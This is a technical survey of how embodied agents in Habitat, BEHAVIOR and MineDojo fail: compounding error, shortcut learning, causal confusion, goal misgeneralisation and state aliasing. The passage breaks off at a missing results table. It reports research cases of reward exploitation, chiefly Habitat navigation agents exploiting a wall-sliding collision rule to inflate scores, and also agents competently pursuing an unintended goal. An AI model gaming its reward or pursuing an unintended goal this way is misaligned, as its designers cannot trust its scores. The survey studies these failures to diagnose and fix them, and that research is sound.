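# Goal Drift and Shortcut Learning in Embodied Agents: Evidence from Habitat, BEHAVIOR and MineDojo

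## The three platforms and the failures they reveal

An embodied agent is a program that uses camera images and other sensor readings to control a real or simulated body. Examples include a program that steers a two-armed robot around a kitchen and one that plays Minecraft from the screen image. Researchers train and test many of these agents in simulation because experiments on physical robots are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce.

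Embodied agents still often fail at tasks that take minutes rather than seconds, and they do so in a few recurring ways. Small errors may compound until the agent is in a situation its training never covered. The agent may stop pursuing its goal and competently do something else. Or it may have relied all along on a cue that happened to work in training. These failures need different fixes. For example, more grasping practice does not help a robot that grasps the wrong object. Much of the evidence comes from three platforms, Habitat, BEHAVIOR and MineDojo, each of which combines a simulator with a set of tasks and rules for scoring them.

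### One episode from start to score

One household task in BEHAVIOR is to put three kitchen appliances in a cabinet and close the cabinet. In each attempt, called an episode, the simulator places a two-armed robot on wheels in a furnished house, and a policy controls the robot. A policy is the learned function that turns the agent's observations and goal into actions.

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the policy that won the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition on the platform. The policy takes in three images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, plus the state of the robot's joints and a code for the task, and outputs the next 30 actions. The robot normally carries out the first 26 of these, compressed into 20 simulator steps, before the policy takes in new images. At 30 steps per second, the policy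 gets new images every two-thirds of a second. The tasks average 6.6 minutes, or about 12,000 steps.

Every image the policy receives after the first depends partly on its earlier actions. For example, a kettle that the robot knocks over in the second minute is still lying there in the fifth.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an episode that ends with all three appliances in the cabinet but the door ajar. The task has four goal conditions, one for each appliance and one for the door. The episode gets a Q-score of 0.75 for meeting three of them, but it does not count as a full success.

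### Habitat

Habitat began at Facebook AI Research as a fast simulator for moving through 3D scans of real buildings. In point-goal navigation the agent has to reach a given coordinate, and in object-goal navigation it has to find any object of a named category, such as a chair. The agent receives a first-person colour or depth image, and usually its own position and heading. It chooses among a few actions (step forward, turn left, turn right, stop) and usually has at most 500 steps. The agent has to choose stop to declare that it has arrived. Under the rule in *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), the episode fails if the agent does this outside a set radius around the goal.

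The standard score is SPL, success weighted by path length, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \text{average over all episodes of } \; S \cdot \min\left(1, \; \ell / p\right)$$

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and p is the length of the path the agent took. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats worked examples in which an agent that succeeds half the time, taking the shortest path whenever it does, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. These agents behave very differently, so SPL alone is a poor guide to what went wrong. SPL also ignores turning on the spot, and *ObjectNav Revisited* warns against comparing it across datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length.

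A companion measure, oracle success, is more diagnostic. It counts an episode as successful if the agent entered the success radius at any moment, even if it didn't stop there. A large gap between oracle success and ordinary success suggests that the agent has trouble stopping at the right time, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

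*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) added homes in which objects can move. Artists made a synthetic version of a scanned apartment, with working drawers and a fridge, in 111 layouts. A simulated Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, has to tidy the house, put away groceries or set a table. It has colour-and-depth cameras on its head and arm, and it senses its joint positions and its own motion. It controls the speed of the base and the position of the hand. The robot receives its goal as coordinates for where each object is now and where it should go. An episode succeeds if every target object ends within 15 cm of its place, in any orientation, and fails if the robot has pressed too hard against its surroundings. To simplify grasping, a single command snaps an object into the gripper once the hand is within 15 cm of it.

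### BEHAVIOR

BEHAVIOR is a Stanford-run collection of 1,000 everyday household activities in a simulator called OmniGibson. Habitat 2.0 leaves out cloth, liquids and cutting. OmniGibson models all of these, along with heating and cooling, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation*. The challenge used 50 of the activities in 2025 and has 100 in 2026, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal.

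The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* allows a policy to use colour images, depth and proprioception (measurements of the robot's own body). The policy may not read object positions or the robot's position in the house from the simulator. It controls the default robot with 23 numbers at each step: three for the base, four for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper. An episode may last up to 1.5 times as long as the average human demonstration of the task, down from twice as long in 2025.

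The organisers write each goal as a list of logical conditions, such as "the jar is inside the cabinet" or "the fridge is closed". The Q-score is the fraction of conditions that hold when the episode ends:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where g is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not. Full-task success is the share of episodes in which every condition holds. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* reports both and ranks teams by Q. Neither takes account of how the robot got there. As Rasouli and colleagues point out, a robot can drop the chopping board on the floor at no cost to its score.

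Each test episode changes the robot's starting pose and the initial state of the objects. According to Larchenko and colleagues, the 2025 challenge had no unseen object categories or new tasks, and it did not test whether a policy understands instructions in words. Their policy learned one code for each of the 50 tasks instead of reading instructions. So a good Q-score is weak evidence that a policy attends to the right things.

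### MineDojo

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a platform built on Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build. The platform has 1,581 programmatic tasks, for which code can check success from the state of the game. These tasks cover survival, harvesting, combat and progressing from wooden tools to better ones. Another 1,560 creative tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no such check.

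The agent sees the same first-person picture as a human player, and it also receives a good deal of information that a household robot would have to work out for itself. MineDojo's *Observation Space* includes the agent's location and health, the contents of its inventory and the names of the blocks immediately around it. At each step the agent moves or turns its view and may also take one other action: use, drop, attack, craft, equip, place or destroy. In MineDojo's *Action Space*, crafting is a single choice from 244 items, available whenever the agent has the ingredients. The agent therefore needs little fine motor control.

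Episode length ranges from short, for milking a nearby cow, to hundreds of thousands of steps for beating the game from scratch, which the platform includes as a "moonshot". The score for programmatic tasks is the percentage of successful episodes, and Fan and colleagues recommend 100 episodes per task. For creative tasks, a human judge or a trained model decides whether the agent succeeded. The prompt is an English sentence. In the animal tasks, the world also contains animals other than the one named, so an agent that acts on a sheep when the prompt named a cow has failed.

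### How the agents learn

The most direct method is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. For the 2026 challenge, the BEHAVIOR organisers released 20,000 demonstrations, about 1,950 hours of people steering the simulated robot by remote control. The leading 2025 entries started from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model already trained on images and text that engineers then fine-tune to output robot actions.

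Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase that number. This takes an enormous amount of experience, so simulator speed matters. Habitat 2.0 runs its Fetch robot at about 1,200 steps per second. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), each BEHAVIOR simulator ran at about 5.5. The hardware and image sizes differ, but this roughly two-hundredfold gap largely explains why trial and error is practical in Habitat and why BEHAVIOR teams rely on demonstrations.

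Writing a reward function by hand for each of MineDojo's roughly three thousand tasks would be impractical, so Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP on Minecraft videos from YouTube. MineCLIP scores how well a gameplay clip matches a text instruction, and this score serves as the learned reward.

While the robot is acting, a language model can also plan, by choosing the next subtask for a learned skill to carry out, or control the robot more directly. For 14 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks in 2026, Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control the robot. It wrote short programs that measured positions in the depth images and sent one movement goal at a time to a conventional controller. On those tasks, it scored far higher than the learned policy.

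### Five ways to fail with a kettle

Suppose a robot has to put a kettle in a cabinet. It learned from demonstrations in which the kettle always stood to the left of the sink, with nothing else on the counter.

The least interesting possibility is that the robot lacks skill. It goes to the kettle and reaches for the handle, but the gripper slips off. Researchers can check this by placing the robot exactly where a demonstrator's robot stood and letting it try again. If the problem is lack of skill, the gripper will slip from there too.

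If the grasp works from there, the problem may have started earlier. For example, the robot may have parked a few centimetres too far from the counter, reached at an awkward angle and tipped the kettle over. No demonstration contains a kettle on its side, so the robot's next actions get progressively worse. This is called compounding error, where failure grows over an episode because each mistake puts the agent in states that its training covered less well.

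A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not part of the task. For example, a robot trained to pick up a kettle may have learned to reach to the left of the sink, so it misses when the kettle is on the right. An object-shift test checks for shortcuts by changing an object's identity, appearance or position while keeping the task the same.

When a toaster sits next to the kettle, the robot puts both in the cabinet. In the demonstrations, putting the kettle away also cleared the counter, and the robot learned to clear the counter. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. The failure is awkward because nothing is wrong with the robot's skills, and a more capable robot would just clear the counter faster.

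Goal drift happens during an episode, when an agent stops pursuing its assigned goal even though its skills still work. For example, a robot carrying a kettle to a cabinet passes an open fridge, puts the kettle inside and starts rearranging the milk. Drift may take a while to appear, so testing for it requires a long-horizon task, in which success depends on many steps that build on one another in one episode.

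These categories overlap. A robot that takes whatever stands to the left of the sink has a shortcut, but it could also be described as having the wrong goal. That second description is useful only if the robot pursues the wrong outcome flexibly, for instance by following the toaster when someone moves it. Drift describes what changed and when, but not why. If the robot stays on task whenever the fridge door is shut, then the sight of an open fridge triggered the drift, and the cause was a shortcut.

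### From label to cause

Robotics papers seldom use this vocabulary. Rasouli and colleagues had eight experts watch 500 recordings of the 2025 winner and sort its failures into ten types. One is "execution order confusion", as when the robot fills both hands before opening the cabinet. Another is "task confusion", as when the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack. Larchenko and colleagues labelled the same policy's failures in 2025, using categories that included "dexterity", "order" and "confusion". *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) distinguishes a slip (the right task, badly executed), a lapse (no progress) and a mistake (a different task completed).

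All of these describe behavior that a viewer can see. *RoboWits* (2026), which separates wrong strategies from failed execution, states that its categories "describe behavior and do not establish its cause".

A video of a robot putting a chicken on a shoe rack doesn't show why it did so. The robot may have switched to a chore that involves shoes, which would be goal drift. The policy may have learned to put down whatever it is holding when it sees a rack, which would be a shortcut. Or an earlier fumble may have left the robot in an unfamiliar position, where its next move was close to arbitrary. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing and rerun the episode, for example by removing the shoe rack or restarting from just before the fumble.

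Simulators make this feasible. For their 2026 entry, Larchenko and colleagues saved the whole scene every 30 steps so that they could reload a moment near a failure and try something different from there. But the organisers warn that the same policy can get different results on the same test instance, because the simulator is not fully deterministic. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the 2025 winner with its published weights, some task scores differed from the posted ones by more than 27%. The versions with and without the shoe rack would therefore each need many runs before a difference between them means anything.

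## Why errors grow and wrong cues are learned

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The policy learns only to predict the demonstrator's next action, and engineers test its predictions on held-out demonstrations. A policy can do very well on this test and still fail at the task, because every observation in the test comes from a run the demonstrator controlled.

### From one mistake to many

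Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations a demonstrator gets into, and an episode lasts T steps. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the demonstrator would have been. So the chance that it makes any mistake at all is at most Tε. After the first mistake there are no guarantees, because the robot may be somewhere no demonstration went. In the worst case the policy gets everything wrong from then on. If a wrong step costs at most 1, the episode costs at most T extra. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

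$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost of an episode, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, so a policy that errs once in a thousand steps could average as many as ten wrong steps per hundred-step episode. The bound is slightly loose. If the first mistake is equally likely at every step, it comes about halfway through on average, and the expected number of wrong steps is nearer 5. The growth is still quadratic in some problems, where doubling the length of the task quadruples the expected number of wrong steps.

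In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed collecting training data in the states that the learned policy visits. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. It then lets that policy act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy visited, adds the answers to the data and retrains on everything. After several rounds, the data include states the policy typically reaches through its own mistakes, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them.

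The guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from starting with an episode that the expert controls throughout and handing the learned policy one more step at a time. Each handover changes one action, which is wrong with probability ε on average and, if wrong, adds at most u to the total cost. Over T handovers, the expected added cost is therefore at most uTε.

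If u is 1, the example above gives 0.1 instead of 10. That comparison slightly favors DAgger, since a policy may well make more errors in the states it reaches itself than in the demonstrator's. The advantage also depends heavily on u. If a kettle tips over on the counter, an expert can recover in a few seconds. If it rolls under the fridge, the whole episode may be lost, in which case u grows with T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs an expert on call, which is expensive for robots. The BEHAVIOR section on small deviations covers how teams have used human corrections.

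### Long chores fail even without compounding

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, ran a policy based on the winning BEHAVIOR entry on four household tasks. Its successful runs averaged 8,557 simulator steps. At 20 steps per policy call, the rate in Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 entry, that makes 427 full calls. Suppose each call has a 0.2% chance of a fatal error, independently of the others. The chance of finishing the chore is then

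$$0.998^{427} \approx 0.43$$

So a policy that acts correctly on 99.8% of its calls fails the chore more than half the time. Halving the error rate per call would raise the success rate to about 65%, and doubling the length of the chore would lower it to about 18%.

In this calculation, call 400 is as risky as call 1, so errors don't compound. A low success rate on a long task is therefore weak evidence of compounding error. To demonstrate compounding, researchers have to show that the risk rises after a small mistake.

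The independence assumption also hides where failures come from. A single difficult grasp that fails 57% of the time, surrounded by 426 harmless calls, gives the same 43% success rate, and practising that grasp would fix the problem. A policy that always succeeds in 43% of kitchens and always fails in the rest, because it relies on something only some kitchens have, gives the same rate too. Neither retrying nor adding more steps of the same kind would change that policy's success rate. The estimate also depends on errors being fatal, and a robot that misses a handle and reaches again loses only a few seconds.

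### Does the penalty for length ever go away?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a policy needs to do well over a whole episode, and found that the answer need not depend on the episode's length. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in reward is at most

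$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward an episode can give and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T appears nowhere.

The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode, instead of counting disagreements step by step. This chance is the same whether it is measured on the learner's runs or the expert's, because the two runs coincide until the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no penalty. Training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the expert took, limits the chance of a disagreement in an episode.

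The result requires three conditions. First, the total reward must have a fixed ceiling, as when a finished chore counts as 1 however long it took. If reward accrues at every step, the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, and for experts who act partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow quadratically. Second, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all do in practice. Third, the candidate policies must include the expert's. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer episodes did not make the cloned policies worse.

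For household robots, I would expect the last condition to be the one that breaks.

A person steering a robot remembers which cupboards are already empty, but a policy that sees only the current image can't keep track of that. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which examined this kind of mismatch in partly observed tasks, reports that the error of cloned policies depended strongly on the horizon, and that the error of DAgger policies depended on it less. It suggests that errors are more likely to grow with the horizon because of misspecification, meaning that no candidate policy matches the expert, than because of a shortage of data.

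Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe an intermediate case. If the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the learner will end up in, total error grows in proportion to T even when the policy can't match the demonstrator exactly. They also found that the benchmarks then popular in imitation research were all easy cases, in which plain cloning works well, so success on them is weak evidence that cloning will work for a kitchen robot.

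A game-playing policy can press exactly the button the expert pressed, but a policy controlling a robot arm nearly always gets the joint velocity slightly wrong. Some disagreement with the expert is then almost certain in any episode, so arguments that count disagreements give nothing useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably.

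The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert's actions keep its own system stable but destabilise the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy the learner settles on goes badly wrong in one of the systems. In a simulation of this kind of problem, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

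This is a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify two remedies. Demonstrations can spread more widely around the ideal path, or the policy can be less simple, for example by committing to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both, on the grounds that a different learning procedure can't remove the problem.

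### What action chunks do

Nearly all robot imitation systems now use action chunking, which means predicting and executing several actions at a time. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances for errors to build up.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this against a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an old image. In their worst-case analysis, the error of a policy that acts on the current state can grow as 2^T over T steps. With chunks of k actions, the bound is (k + 1)^(T/k), which is far smaller. The policy with the old image has the same bound as the chunks, even though it still makes a decision at every step. Older images help because less of the robot's own error has accumulated in them.

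On 90 simulated tabletop tasks, the policy without chunks or delay succeeded 68.9% of the time, the chunked policy 89.2%, and the delayed policy 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a stand, the policy without either succeeded 28.0% of the time, the chunked policy 75.2%, and the delayed policy 51.6%, so delay explains only part of chunking's benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to chunks combining predictions from images of different ages, which works somewhat like averaging several models.

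*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on human habits. A person opening a drawer often pauses at the handle before pulling. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy with no memory can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. Executing a chunk of actions avoids this problem because the chunk contains the whole pause. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with scripted experts that needed no memory, replanning at every step tended to work best. On a furniture-assembly task, training on expert corrections made much less difference than this change of expert. Executing long chunks also stopped helping once the policies had a long enough history of images. The success of chunking is therefore weaker evidence of compounding error than roboticists have tended to assume.

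### Cues that work until the policy is in charge

Errors can also come from the cues a policy has learned to use. To give a simple example of a shortcut, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes changed position, because it had learned to classify them by location.

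At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same arrangement cannot distinguish them. A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because any bias in how people collect the data remains. The rule a network learns depends on its architecture, loss and training procedure as well as the data. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned the location rule.

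Shortcuts can take a worse form in robots, because the policy's own behavior can produce the cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the driver's actions very well, but on the road the light never comes on unless the policy has already braked. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better. De Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion when a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

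They reproduced the effect by displaying the previous action on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, this extra information improved the policy's predictions on held-out demonstrations and lowered its score in play. They also reprint results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of where the car had been:

| | With history | Without history |
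|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the demonstrations better and drove much worse.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) narrowed the explanation to one cue, the expert's previous action, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In a hundred-step demonstration where a car waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that always repeats the expert's previous action would get 99 steps right. It would miss the step where the car starts moving, so it would never drive off.

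Wen and colleagues proposed that a policy learns to copy its previous action when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive images are often enough to recover it. To look for copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated control tasks, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the clone than for the expert. Some cloned running robots never started moving.

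Researchers disagree about what to call this. Spencer and colleagues deny that it is a causal problem, because the policy can observe every relevant variable. Cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy able to represent the expert. In their view, feedback merely pushes the robot into states that the training data covered poorly, and the policy's few errors are concentrated where they do the most damage. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which part of the correct output can be copied directly from the input. Copying is then the exact solution to the training problem, and no amount of data removes it. The paper also notes that each existing fix has addressed one version of the problem and none has been shown to transfer to another.

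Whichever description is right, a lower prediction error on demonstrations is no evidence that the extra input helped.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy that relies on the wrong cue may just fumble. The more worrying possibility is goal misgeneralisation, where it does something else well.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward was correctly tied to the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

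Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Some tasks need more variation, though. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

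Langosco and colleagues identify two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one during training but differ from it later. Both conditions are common in household tasks, and neither depends on a reward, so the problem can also arise when agents learn from demonstrations. If putting the kettle away always clears the counter in the demonstrations, the agent could learn either one as the goal.

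Langosco and colleagues give a better reason to talk about goals in another game than in CoinRun, where the behavior could be an ordinary location shortcut. In this game, the agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, wherever the keys were. Formally, they ask whether the behavior is more probable for an agent optimising some reward than for a policy that isn't optimising anything, which they computed for a small grid world. In a kitchen, the practical substitute is to move the toaster and see whether the robot follows it.

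### When two stages look the same

In goal misgeneralisation, the policy has the wrong goal before the episode begins. A policy can also start out correctly and then go wrong through state aliasing, where it can't tell which stage of the task it is in because two stages look alike but require different actions.

*MemoAct* (2026) gives a simple example in which a robot has to tap a red square both before and after a blue one. The view at the red square is identical each time, so a policy that sees only the current image can't know whether to go to the blue square or move on. *Chronos* (2026) states the condition formally. Two histories h and h′ end in the same observation, but the expert acts differently:

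$$o_t = o'_t \quad \text{but} \quad \pi^*(h) \ne \pi^*(h')$$

More demonstrations don't help a memoryless policy. If they contain both continuations equally often, the policy can at best choose correctly half the time. It would then complete a task with three such points one time in eight, even if every movement were perfect. *TaskAnchor* (2026) likewise finds that policies which react only to the current view routinely fail at such points despite having the necessary skills. The robot appears to have abandoned its goal, although its input still contains the same instruction.

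Aliasing is common in household tasks. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an object on a table may still need to be picked up, may have slipped from the robot's grasp, or may already be where the robot was meant to put it. According to *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a policy has a memory problem when the task requires information from before the period its inputs cover.

Giving the policy more history, the obvious remedy, makes it more likely to copy its previous action. Zeng and colleagues cite causal confusion as the reason most robot policies still take only one or two images as input. One compromise, discussed in the section on BEHAVIOR robots that lose their place, is to give the policy a compact record of the current stage.

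### What each mechanism predicts

Lengthening a task, changing an object or changing the instruction affects each of these mechanisms differently. The table applies when each mechanism acts alone and the robot has the skills the changed task requires.

| Mechanism | The task gets longer | An object changes | The instruction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, independent risk | Success falls by the same factor for each added stretch | Little effect | Little effect |
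| Compounding error | Success falls faster than constant risk predicts, and failures follow earlier slips | Little effect, unless the new object causes more slips | Little effect if the demonstrations cover the new task equally well |
| Shortcut | Little effect while the cue remains valid | Failure even on a short task, with behavior following the cue | The robot repeats the old task if the scene alone predicted its actions in training |
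| Action copying | More failures if there are more points where the action must change | Little effect | The robot carries on with its current action if the instruction changes midway |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Little effect, with the same wrong outcome pursued for longer | Skilled pursuit of the wrong outcome once it comes apart from the intended one | Skilled pursuit of the old outcome if training never separated it from the instruction |
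| State aliasing | Success falls with each added pair of look-alike stages, and extra steps alone do little | Success rises if the change makes the stages look different | Success rises if the new instruction names the current stage |

Making a task longer does little to distinguish these explanations, since four of the six predict lower success. A better test is to run a failing late stage by itself from a demonstrator's starting position. The policy should now succeed if compounding errors caused the failure, because the earlier slips are gone, but it should fail about as often as before if the cause was aliasing, because the image is just as ambiguous.

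## Habitat: navigation agents that exploited sliding along walls

A policy trained by trial and error learns what its surroundings look like and how they respond to its actions. In a simulator, programmers choose the rules for those responses. One of Habitat's rules let agents slide along walls they walked into, and point-goal agents learned to exploit it.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues checked whether scores in Habitat predict scores on a real robot, and discovered that their agents exploited sliding along walls. These point-goal agents moved 25 cm or turned 30° at a time, and had at most 200 steps to stop within 20 cm of the goal.

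### What the collision rule allowed

When an agent in Habitat stepped into an obstacle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. If the simulator cancelled only the part of the movement that pointed into the wall, a 25 cm step that met a wall at an angle of 30° would still carry the agent about 22 cm along it. The real robot in the study, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, stops when its bump sensor touches something and has to turn away before it can continue.

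Sliding was common in simulators at the time. DeepMind Lab, for example, also enabled it by default. Sliding makes control smoother for human players.

Reinforcement learning encouraged agents to slide along walls. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, use a typical navigation reward of 10 points for success, plus the distance gained towards the goal, minus 0.01 for every step. Turning away from a wall uses steps without gaining distance, while sliding gains distance on every step. Sliding could also improve SPL, because Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to end. If the agent slid around a corner, that line went through the wall, and the recorded path could be shorter than any route a robot could drive.

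### Comparing the simulator with a real room

To measure how well the simulator predicts reality, Kadian and colleagues proposed the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' scores in simulation and on the robot:

$$\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2 \, \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

Here s is a model's score in simulation, r is its score in reality, and the bars denote averages over all models. A value near 1 means that models that do better in simulation tend to do better on the robot, while a value near 0 means that simulation scores don't help predict real ones. The coefficient doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores, so a simulator that gave every model twice its real score would still get a 1.

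The researchers scanned a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres, with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then tested nine navigation models on the same routes, both on a robot in the real room and in simulation. The models differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used to train them. Each model attempted five routes per layout three times, for a total of 405 runs on the robot, which took about 40 hours, and 405 in simulation.

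| | Sliding on (2019 challenge settings) | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models whose SPL order reversed, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The right-hand column shows the best result from a search over sliding (on or off) and eleven levels of actuation noise, which is random error in how far the agent moves or turns. The best noise level was zero, the same as in the challenge settings, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

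The coefficient for success was so low partly because nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation. That left little variation to compare with the wide range of results on the robot.

Nine models are also very few for estimating a correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.10 to 0.91 for the coefficient of 0.603, and 0.50 to 0.97 for the coefficient of 0.875. Kadian and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same models and in the same room that they had used to choose the best settings. The room was easy to navigate. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis, notes that it had large boxes for obstacles, an even floor and no doors. The exact coefficients are therefore not very reliable, but later experiments clearly show that sliding can distort comparisons.

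### Shortcut, reward exploit or wrong simulator?

Kadian and colleagues call the behavior cheating. It resembles a shortcut because it works in training and fails elsewhere, but the agent had learned something false about how real bodies move rather than followed a misleading cue in the image. In the simulator, where bodies could slide along walls, sliding was a good way to reach the goal. The agent also had the right goal, since it went to the coordinate and stopped there.

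The training procedure optimised correctly, but the simulator modelled walls incorrectly. The remedy is therefore to correct the rule about walls, and the reward can stay the same. With sliding disabled and the same reward, Monaci and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded 81.7% of the time on a related task. One could still call the sliding behaviour a reward exploit, because the agent earned reward for routes that its designers would have rejected. In the MineDojo case, by contrast, an agent can exploit the learned reward itself.

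The published scores suggest that learning to exploit sliding explains only part of the score inflation. Kadian and colleagues tested all nine models, three of which had trained with sliding on, in held-out scenes from Gibson, a set of scanned buildings. Turning sliding off lowered the average SPL of those three from 0.61 to 0.34, but it also lowered the average of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46. Much of the inflation therefore came from agents sliding past ordinary collisions. The drop was larger for the first three, but training with sliding may not fully explain the difference, since they had also trained without actuation noise.

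In the robot tests by Kadian and colleagues, the three models trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 in the real room, against 0.55 for the other six. These results don't really support their claim that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Perhaps the models had few chances to slide in a room with a few large boxes.

The Gibson results show why held-out scenes could not reveal the problem. When tested with sliding on, a depth-camera model trained with sliding scored 0.66, and one trained without it scored 0.68. With sliding off, they scored 0.35 and 0.59. A new building has a different layout, but the simulator applies the same collision rule to its walls. Testing in more buildings would therefore have given a more precise estimate of performance with sliding on. To reveal a shortcut, a test has to change what the policy relies on, and the stars and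 moons test failed to do this because the shapes stayed in the same corners.

### Corrupted cameras and motors

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) made such changes systematically in *ROBUSTNAV*, using a different simulator, RoboTHOR. They trained point-goal and object-goal agents under normal conditions, then tested them in unseen apartments after degrading the colour camera or altering how the agents moved. The table gives success rates in per cent, with camera faults at their most severe.

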